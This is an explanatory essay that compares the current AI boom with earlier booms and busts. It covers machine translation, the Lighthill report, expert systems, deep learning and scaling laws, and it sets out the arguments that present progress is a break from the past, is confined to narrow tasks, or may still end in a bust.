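# Is the present AI boom different from earlier ones?

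## Earlier AI booms and how they ended

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Since the 1950s it has gone through AI booms, when funding, interest and expectations grow fast, and AI winters, when funding and interest fall after expectations are disappointed. The present boom began in about 2012, and people disagree over whether it resembles earlier ones. Some think its gains differ in kind from those of earlier booms (the break view). Others think AI has solved only specified tasks, meaning tasks whose inputs, permitted outputs and measure of success somebody fixed in advance, and that this is not progress towards general ability (the narrow-task view). A third group thinks the technical advance is real but the boom can still end in a bust,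 as others did (the cycle view).

### Neural networks, training, benchmarks and distribution shift

Most of today's AI consists of neural networks, which are large formulas made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s was an early example. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that its crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs.

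Training means setting the weights from examples. The computer takes an example with a known answer, compares its output with that answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example. After enough examples, the computer can use the weights to tell a 3 from an 8, even though nobody has written a rule for doing so.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights cannot learn every pattern. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one input is 1. It switches on when its weighted total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t must be at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must be larger than t. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both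 inputs are 1. Extra layers remove this limit, but training them requires working out how much each weight in the middle contributed to the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution, back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's contribution. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might contain ten thousand photographs, each with a correct label, and score a program by the share it labels correctly. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. A program trained on daylight photographs may do very well on other daylight photographs and badly on pictures taken at night, so its score on a daylight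 benchmark, though accurate, is a poor guide to how it will perform at night.

### Early promises and the end of translation money

The founders of AI expected general results soon. Herbert Simon, who later won a Turing Award, wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Haigh quotes both forecasts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*). The field missed both deadlines, 1985 and 1970, by a wide margin.

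Machine translation was the first area to lose its sponsors. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English, and American agencies funded about a decade of further work. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on that spending. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

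The committee's measurements supported this. In tests with physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Having people edit the output narrowed these gaps but eliminated the savings. The Air Force's machine-aided translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33.

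ALPAC also printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. In one, the guinea pigs had become "maritime piglets", and another left the reader to choose between "still/yet/more/back". The committee set these beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil", which read much better although they were ten years older. The 1954 program had to handle only sentences that its makers had picked, while the later programs had to translate ordinary text. This is an early form of distribution shift, although programmers wrote these systems by hand and did not train them.

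Hutchins (1996), reassessing the report thirty years later in *ALPAC*, calls it a major flaw that the committee compared general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a small demonstration built for a restricted set of sentences. Hutchins also puts actual American spending on translation research at $12–13 million, not the $20 million the committee reported. The criticism of the method is fair, but it does not refute the committee's point that sponsors had seen a "deceptively encouraging" demonstration and paid for what it seemed to promise. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, though projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

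### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. It published his paper, with replies by specialists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). According to Haigh, the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill found that programs worked when their authors had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject, and that general-purpose programs had disappointed everywhere. He thought the main cause was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must examine multiplies with every step it looks ahead.

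In chess, for example, suppose a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking ahead one move by each side then means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and looking ahead d moves, counting both sides' moves, means examining 30 to the power d.

| Moves ahead (both sides counted) | Positions | Time at a million positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
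| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

Lighthill did not expect better hardware to rescue methods that relied on searching, because a computer 900 times as fast could search only two moves further ahead.

John McCarthy of Stanford, another founder of the field, thought Lighthill had presented an old problem as a new discovery. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* replied that researchers had known of the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a program can discard all but the five most promising moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead produces fewer than 10 million positions, which it can examine in ten seconds. But the program needs knowledge to choose those five. Lighthill argued that people had to supply this knowledge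 afresh for each subject, so the intelligence in the program was really theirs. McCarthy agreed that nobody yet knew how to represent such knowledge well in a computer, and took this as the reason to continue the research.

Lighthill's report was wrong on some points and right on others. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", but by 1996, Haigh recounts, commercial cheque-reading machines were using neural networks from Bell Labs to recognise digits. Lighthill also reported a widely held view among students of the subject that no highly general system able to learn over a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did.

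SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT, seemed to contradict Lighthill. It held a typed conversation in English about a simulated table covered with blocks. It carried out commands to stack them, worked out what "it" referred to, and answered questions about what it had just done. Lighthill admired the thesis, but he pointed out in a postscript that a large computer had been just enough for a slow conversation about a table top, and that a wider world would bring back the combinatorial explosion. In a 1991 interview cited in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even among its blocks. McCarthy had already complained of a wider habit among researchers, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. They would get a computer to do something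 new and publish the fact, with little account of how the program worked or what it would do in another case.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Many histories date a first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. Senator (2026) follows this account in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper on the lessons of the 1980s for the present boom. Haigh looked for quantitative evidence of this winter and found none. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, SIGART, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 in mid-1978. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the decade.

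Membership measures interest, not funding, and Haigh acknowledges that the most prominent American laboratories may have suffered. They had relied on generous grants from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, until 1973, when Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. In Britain, the academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. These losses came from separate decisions and affected a few places while the field around them grew.

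If Haigh is right, there has been only one general AI winter, which began in the late 1980s. One winter is not enough to show that AI booms end every fifteen years or so, or that the present boom must end for that reason. People who hold the cycle view would need evidence that the causes of the 1980s collapse are at work again.

### Expert systems

The boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human experts. An expert system has a store of rules and an "inference engine" that applies them. A rule for assembling computer orders might read, "If the order contains a disk drive and no cabinet has a free slot, then add a cabinet." The engine compares the facts of the case with the "if" part of each rule, carries out the "then" part of one that fits, and adds the result to the facts. The new cabinet may need a power supply, so another rule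 now applies. The engine repeats these steps until no rule produces a new fact. Other systems work backward from a suspected conclusion to the facts that would support it.

Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. They traced each mistake to the rules that caused it and asked the expert for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's chief promoter, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a skilled professional.

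His best evidence came from industry. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn a customer's order for a VAX computer into a configuration that the factory could assemble. The first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and Haigh notes that nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems told the story. By the usual estimates, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985.

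The weaknesses of expert systems became clear once other companies tried to copy DEC. The systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. In the example above, if the company starts selling a drive that sits on a desk, the program will still add a cabinet for it, because it has no common sense to override the rule. Acquiring the knowledge was slow and expensive, and made up most of the cost of a system. The programs also could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever the business changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Companies that had bought the software to reduce their need for scarce experts had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it. Deep learning derives its rules from examples, so it may avoid at least the cost of interviewing experts.

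In the 1980s, Doug Lenat started the Cyc project to fix this brittleness by writing down everyday knowledge. He expected the work to take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would have enough knowledge stored to learn the rest by reading. Cyc eventually held 30 million rules but never became able to teach itself.

### The boom and bust of the 1980s

Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project, which included plans for computers that people could address in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a response on the scale of the space shuttle. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Haigh, it rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. The test case was to be a self-driving military vehicle.

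Some researchers saw early that the boom could collapse. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed because the vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation led nowhere, every start-up failed, the large companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought this unlikely, but said some colleagues already called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

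At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle project and moved the money towards high-performance computing. AI start-ups lost their market. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and by 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the height of the 1980s boom. But funding kept rising in South Korea, and the technology remained in use. Programmers still wrote rule-based software, now under the name "business logic", and Oracle built rule processing into its databases.

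### What to check in the present boom

The technical causes differ from case to case, and each suggests a different test for current systems. The translation programs and SHRDLU impressed people with material chosen for them, so a current system should be tested on inputs that its makers did not select. The computing that search programs needed multiplied with every step, so a test of a current method should measure how much more computing each further gain requires. Expert systems were hard to keep correct as the world changed, so a third test is how much work a system needs to stay correct after its first success.

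Passing all of these would not rule out a bust, because the 1980s bust also had financial causes. XCON worked, but the industry that grew up around it still failed. Senator gives several reasons. The software companies mostly sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, while customers wanted finished systems for their own business. Many systems also automated too little of a job to matter. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed well saved little time. Meanwhile, firms such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, until much cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases. They also began as a bold idea that might not have been practical, pursued by start-ups with university connections, but companies could use them without a staff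 of rare specialists, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

The last cause is dependence on a few sources of money. Early AI researchers had little to sell and needed expensive computers, so they had to persuade a few sponsors that a spectacular success was close. When those sponsors changed their minds, they cut good work along with bad. DARPA's speech recognition research, for example, was going well when the agency turned away from Strategic Computing. Private companies now supply far more of the money, over $252 billion in 2024 according to a figure Senator cites. The comparable risk today depends on how much of that money comes from customers paying for results and how much comes from investors still waiting for them.

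## The case that this boom is different in kind

XCON, SHRDLU and the early translation programs had little in common. Each was a separate piece of work, and success with one did not make the next much easier. People who hold the break view think this has changed. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Since 2012 AI has improved quickly in many unrelated fields, such as recognising images, translating and predicting the shapes of proteins.
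2. One family of methods, deep learning, produced these gains.
3. The gains came sooner than informed people expected.
4. Performance rises predictably as developers add computing power and data.
5. People use the results outside the laboratory.

Conclusion: the present gains differ in kind from those of earlier booms.

The conclusion is not certain, since any method can stop producing progress. The argument depends mostly on the premise about a single family of methods. If one method solved ten problems, each success is evidence that it can solve the next, whereas ten successes from ten unrelated tricks would give little reason to expect an eleventh.

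Anyone can check that premise by looking at how the systems work. Only the record in each field can settle the questions of breadth, timing and use outside the laboratory. Researchers have measured predictability for one quantity, the error in predicting text, but it is less clear that it extends to the work people want done.

### Who holds this view

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) made the case early in "Deep learning", a review for *Nature*. They expected many more successes soon because the method "requires very little engineering by hand", so it can easily take advantage of more computation and data. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, concluded more broadly from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computation. He argues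 that building human knowledge into a program helps within the span of one research project, but over a slightly longer time much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The essay generalises from cases like this one, so it describes the direction of progress but not its speed.

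Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grants in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI uses a variety of methods. But he holds that they are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful". In the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, calls AI the most powerful tool humanity has ever created.

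Most of these people work or have worked for companies that sell AI. Haigh does not, and he doubts that language models lead to general intelligence. Yet he writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* that the machine-learning tools of the 2010s "exceeded expectations in one application after another", which supports the premises about breadth and timing.

### How a deep network learns

Training shifts a network's weights to reduce its error, and gradient descent is the rule for how far and in which direction to shift each one. Developers first choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, and should turn the input 2 into 10. With w = 3, it outputs 6. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The slope of the loss, the rate at which it changes as w grows, is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The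 slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the loss. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which moves w from 3 to 3.8. The output rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step reduces the loss to 2.07.

A real network has millions or billions of weights. Back-propagation finds the slope for each weight in a single backward pass through the layers, and the program then adjusts all the weights at once. The program estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples each time, because going through the whole collection before every step would be slow. Researchers then measure the network's performance on a test set of examples not used in training.

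Depth matters because useful distinctions often don't match simple differences in the raw data. LeCun and colleagues use the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may differ in nearly every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may differ in few. A single layer working on pixels cannot reliably tell the dog from the wolf. Engineers used to solve this by designing a "feature extractor", a program that turned the pixels into more useful measurements, but they needed a different one for each kind of data. In a deep network, the first layer typically comes to detect edges, the second arrangements of edges, and the third parts of familiar objects. Gradient descent produces these layers without anyone designing them, and the same procedure works on sound or text.

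Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture because an edge can appear anywhere, had existed since the early 1990s. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives two usual reasons for their sudden success in 2012. The first is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, which offered far more examples than earlier collections. The second is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of what training requires.

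AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a large margin, had eight layers and 60 million weights, and took six days to train on two GPUs. LeCun and colleagues report that GPUs had made training 10 or 20 times faster in speech recognition. Without a similar speed-up, one AlexNet run would have taken two to four months, and researchers usually need many runs before one works.

### Transformers and general-purpose models

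Recurrent networks, the usual choice for language in 2015, read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. They tend to lose information from early words, and they can't process the tenth word until they have finished the ninth, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused.

In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, which processes all the words together. Its main operation is self-attention, which Chawla and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "julia is a better language than python", where "python" could mean a snake. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, from which it computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "python" with the key of every word in the sentence. It turns the results into shares that add up to one, then averages the values in those proportions to produce a new list for "python". If "language"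 gets a share of 0.6 and "julia" 0.3, the new list moves towards programming and away from snakes. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes rules for which words affect which.

LeCun and colleagues predicted in 2015 that language systems built on recurrent networks would improve by "selectively attending to one part at a time". Attention did improve language systems, but the design that succeeded was not recurrent.

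Pre-training gives a transformer its broad range of skills. The network predicts each next word in a very large collection of text from the words before it, and the training program adjusts the network's weights after each batch of errors. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. It also contains solved exercises, translations beside their originals, and programs beside descriptions of what they do, so a network that gets better at predicting all of it picks up some ability to solve exercises, translate and program. The result is a general-purpose model, which people can apply to many tasks without rebuilding it for each.

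In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this stage to make models better at solving science problems, writing code and following instructions.

AlexNet, a protein predictor and a chatbot all learn by gradient descent through many layers, which supports the premise that they share a common method. But specialists chose different designs, data and loss functions for each. The case for a common method is strongest for general-purpose models, which use one set of weights for many tasks.

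### Why neural networks disappointed earlier

If the method is so general, it is odd that it spent decades out of favour. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) separates three questions that people tend to run together: what a network can represent, what it can learn from a limited number of examples, and whether anyone can train it in practice.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 result was about what a network can represent. A single unit cannot switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even the best one gets one of the four cases wrong, and no amount of data helps. Mathematicians later proved that adding one layer, if it is wide enough, lets a network approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. But that layer may have to be enormously wide. For some functions, a deep network needs only a modest number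 of units where a shallow one needs exponentially many.

A network that can represent the right answer may still be unable to learn it from the available data. By a standard statistical guarantee, a network needs roughly 3,200 examples per weight before its score on the training examples reliably predicts its score on new ones. A network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million labelled examples, which nobody had in the 1980s. By the same reasoning, AlexNet would have needed some 190 billion examples, but it did well with about a million. The guarantee covers even the worst function a network could settle on, whereas gradient descent seems to favour simple ones. Researchers can prove this only for restricted cases, so the explanation for deep learning's success is less well established than the success itself.

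Learned representations make limited data more useful, for example in modeling language. Before neural language models, programs counted short sequences of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word sequences, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A neural network represents words with similar uses as similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about "Tuesday" also helps it with "Wednesday".

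The remaining obstacle was training. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete even for a network of three units, so no known method is fast in every case. Deep networks also had the problem of vanishing gradients. Back-propagation multiplies the error signal by a factor at every layer. If the factor is one half, after 20 layers the signal is about a millionth of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn.

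Researchers eased this with better starting weights, connections that skip layers, and units that pass positive signals through without shrinking them. LeCun and colleagues report that in large networks, gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a poor setting from which every small change makes things worse, a problem researchers had also feared.

In the late 1990s a convolutional network was reading more than 10 per cent of cheques in the United States, although most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks. The method worked where examples were plentiful and a small network was enough. More data, faster chips and better training techniques then widened the range of problems that neural networks could solve.

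Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that later work eased the old barriers without eliminating them, and they do not claim that the theorems caused the winters. Their account is still useful for the view that this boom is different in kind, because it gives a reason why the same idea could fail in 1990 and succeed in 2012.

### The scaling law, and why both sides cite it

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −log p. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of about 2.1, and certainty gives 0. The model's overall loss is the average over many words.

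In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues reported that this loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training (compute). For compute C the law has the form

L = a × C^(−0.05)

where a is a constant. With ten times the compute, the loss is 10^(−0.05) = 0.89 times what it was, a cut of about 11 per cent. To halve it, the factor k must satisfy k^(−0.05) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^20, or about a million.

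| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.79 |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 |
| 1 million times | 0.50 |

The exponent depends on the data and the method. Fuller versions of the formula add a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Compute alone is also not enough. Later work found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, so the best use of 100 times the compute is a model about ten times as large, trained on about ten times as much text.

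People who think this boom is different in kind cite the scaling law because it lets a company estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it. Builders of expert systems had no comparable way to predict results. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar describe the change as a shift from "hard walls" to smooth curves.

Sceptics point out that each further 11 per cent cut in loss takes ten times as much computation as the last, which resembles the arithmetic that worried Lighthill. Under this law, the 900-fold increase in computation that lets a chess program search two moves deeper cuts a language model's loss by 29 per cent. Sutton's argument therefore depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, or on somebody continuing to pay more for it.

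Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about how much a cut of that size matters. The little direct evidence favours the view that this boom is a break from earlier ones. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76, only 23 per cent lower, for a later model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But the comparison overstates the effect of the lower loss, because the loss covers only pre-training and some of the later model's ability must come from reinforcement learning.

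### Better algorithms and better data

The scaling law applies to a fixed method, but methods have changed quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research. He also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

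OpenAI's measurements also show how fast a trend can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all scored on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, rightly takes the same figures as evidence against the idea that pre-training has stopped producing gains. But anyone who had extended the line from 2025 would have badly underestimated the improvement, though this error favours the break view. The law forecasts what more compute will do for a known method, but not when new methods will arrive.

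Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a design that reduces compute use by a tenth in one run and by three-quarters in another 100,000 times as large. A laboratory with little compute might never notice that such a design was useful. This fits Sutton's lesson fairly well, since an algorithm that makes better use of large computers is still a general method.

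Data fits this case less well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. People had improved the data by scraping more widely and by filtering and extracting text more carefully, which takes human judgement. The training runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio may not hold for the largest models.

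Any claim about the speed of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years it examined as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. If he is right, "twice as fast" and "exponentially more powerful" reflect the choice of index as much as the systems. His objection does not apply to the loss, which has a fixed mathematical definition, though few buyers choose a model on that basis.

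### What learning does to the old causes of failure

The programs of the 1950s and 1970s impressed people with material that their makers had picked. Machine learning reduces this problem because researchers now test systems on examples held back from training, and anybody can ask a general-purpose model a question its developers never saw. But the held-back examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a high score is still little evidence that a system will work when its inputs differ from the training data (distribution shift).

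The combinatorial explosion has also become less severe. Lighthill thought that, for each new subject, people would have to supply the knowledge that narrows a search. Training now supplies it, and DeepMind's programs used judgement learned this way to play Go, which is much harder to search than chess. Part of the computation has moved from the search to the training run, where, under the scaling law, each equal gain again requires multiplying the computing power.

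Building an expert system took months of interviews with specialists. Machine learning removes that step, but people now have to prepare the data. They labelled ImageNet by hand. Pre-training on text needs no labels, but Patel and Han's result suggests that choosing and cleaning the text matters more than the design of the network.

Brittleness is harder to judge. A model trained on a large part of the world's text has been trained on many descriptions of desks, so it will probably not add a cabinet for a disk drive that sits on one. But when it does go wrong, nobody can trace the error to the rule that caused it, as a knowledge engineer could, because the knowledge is spread over billions of weights. Learning reduces silly errors at the edge of a system's knowledge and shifts effort from writing rules to checking answers.

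Upkeep has changed in a similar way. A developer can update a neural network by training it on newer data, without the staff DEC needed to revise its rules. But a full training run is expensive. Haigh cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4.

Machine learning does not address the financial causes of the 1980s bust, such as products that customers did not want and dependence on a few sponsors.

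### Haigh's comparison of the two eras

Haigh sets the AI of the twentieth century beside that of the twenty-first, and the differences are mostly the ones the break view needs.

| | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century |
|---|---|---|
| Where most work happens | Universities | Companies |
| Who pays | Governments | Investors |
| How programs reach answers | Searching with rules of thumb | Statistical prediction |
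| Where the rules come from | People write them | The system trains itself on data |
| Where the knowledge lies | In explicit statements | Across connection weights |
| Use outside the laboratory | Rare | Wide, on the platforms of large technology firms |
| Main criticism | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased and in the hands of a few firms |

He also lists what has not changed. Both eras had a lot of hype, and the recent one has more. Both needed the fastest computers available. In both, the technology was only loosely connected to how people think, and "AI" was a label for an arbitrary collection of technologies.

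That last continuity is compatible with the premise about one family of methods. Haigh is describing the label "AI", which companies attach to whatever they are selling. The premise concerns the systems behind the main gains since 2012, which do share a way of learning, but deep learning is not responsible for everything now called AI.

This boom also differs in who pays for it, but that difference does not clearly favour the break view. Investors can supply much more money than government agencies did, but they can also withdraw it. Jerry Kaplan co-founded Teknowledge, one of the companies that started the expert systems boom. Asked at the Computer History Museum whether the present boom is different, he answered, "It's different just like last time", and predicted that the bubble would burst. The five premises of the break view concern technology and its use, not share prices or debt, so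 all of them could be true and the bubble could still burst.

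## The case that only narrow, specified tasks have been solved

People who hold the narrow-task view can accept most of the case that this boom differs from earlier ones, including the quick gains in many fields. But they deny that solving specified tasks, however many, brings anyone closer to a machine with general ability.

### What makes a task specified

A fully specified task has fixed inputs, fixed outputs, a score, and either a large stock of examples or a program that can simulate the consequences of each choice using little compute. The game of Go has all four, unlike running a household, which has none.

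| Part | Go | Running a household |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A board of 361 points, each empty, black or white, and the moves so far | Whatever happens, including a tax letter, a smell of gas or a child who won't explain what is wrong |
| Outputs | One of at most 361 points, or a pass | Anything a person can say, do, buy or put off |
| Score | The rules decide who has won | The people who live there disagree, and some results take years to show |
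| Examples or simulator | A program can play itself millions of times in a few days | Each day happens once, and no program can replay it |

Gradient descent needs the same four parts, with the loss as the score, and benchmarks need most of them. The strongest form of this view is therefore an argument about sampling. The successes since 2012, and the benchmark scores that record them, come mostly from tasks that have all four parts. This makes them poor evidence of how AI would do on other work, just as a telephone survey is poor evidence about people without telephones.

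General-purpose models make the narrow-task view harder to maintain. Their pre-training is a specified task, since predicting the next word has all four parts, but people then use the trained models for requests that nobody specified. Defenders of the view have to argue either that these requests closely resemble the training text or that the models handle them badly, and researchers can test both claims.

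### Whether narrow successes are steps towards general ability

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the assumption that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress towards AI. He called this the first-step fallacy, borrowing the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey did get a few metres closer, but climbing taller trees will never produce a rocket, so height is the wrong measure of progress.

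In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames overconfident predictions on four fallacies, the first of which is treating success on a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. Her examples include Deep Blue, the chess computer that commentators hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and Watson, the quiz-show program that IBM called "a first step into cognitive systems". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh writes that programs mastered chess only with techniques of little relevance to other tasks, and that IBM lost billions trying to build a health-care business on Watson's victory.

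Mitchell's other example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that people called a step toward general intelligence. Its successors use the same basic method and do much more. In this case, unlike the monkey's climb up the tree, one success did make the next easier. This does not show that the line of progress leads to general ability, but there is now some evidence that the line exists.

One reply to Dreyfus, that enough narrow skills might add up to a general one, is weak if it means a large collection of separate programs, because somebody still has to decide which program a new situation calls for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this decision was the essential part. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a 2021 workshop at which he defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what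 to do". An insect larva can be competent at a task without grasping its purpose, whereas an intelligent agent chooses among many methods and notices when one is failing. David Krakauer, another speaker, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent.

The reply is stronger for a single network trained on many tasks. Such a network has to infer from the request which of its skills apply, so it does some of the choosing that Dennett had in mind. How well it chooses when a request is unlike anything in its training is an empirical question.

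### What looks hard, and what names suggest

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for machines. The reverse is often true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Researchers at DeepMind described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. A program's success at a task people find hard is therefore weak evidence that it can do what everybody does without effort. Likewise, a model that gets a child's riddle wrong may still be good at difficult work.

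The third fallacy is describing programs with words that imply human abilities. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He advised them to use "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in an IBM executive's statement that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

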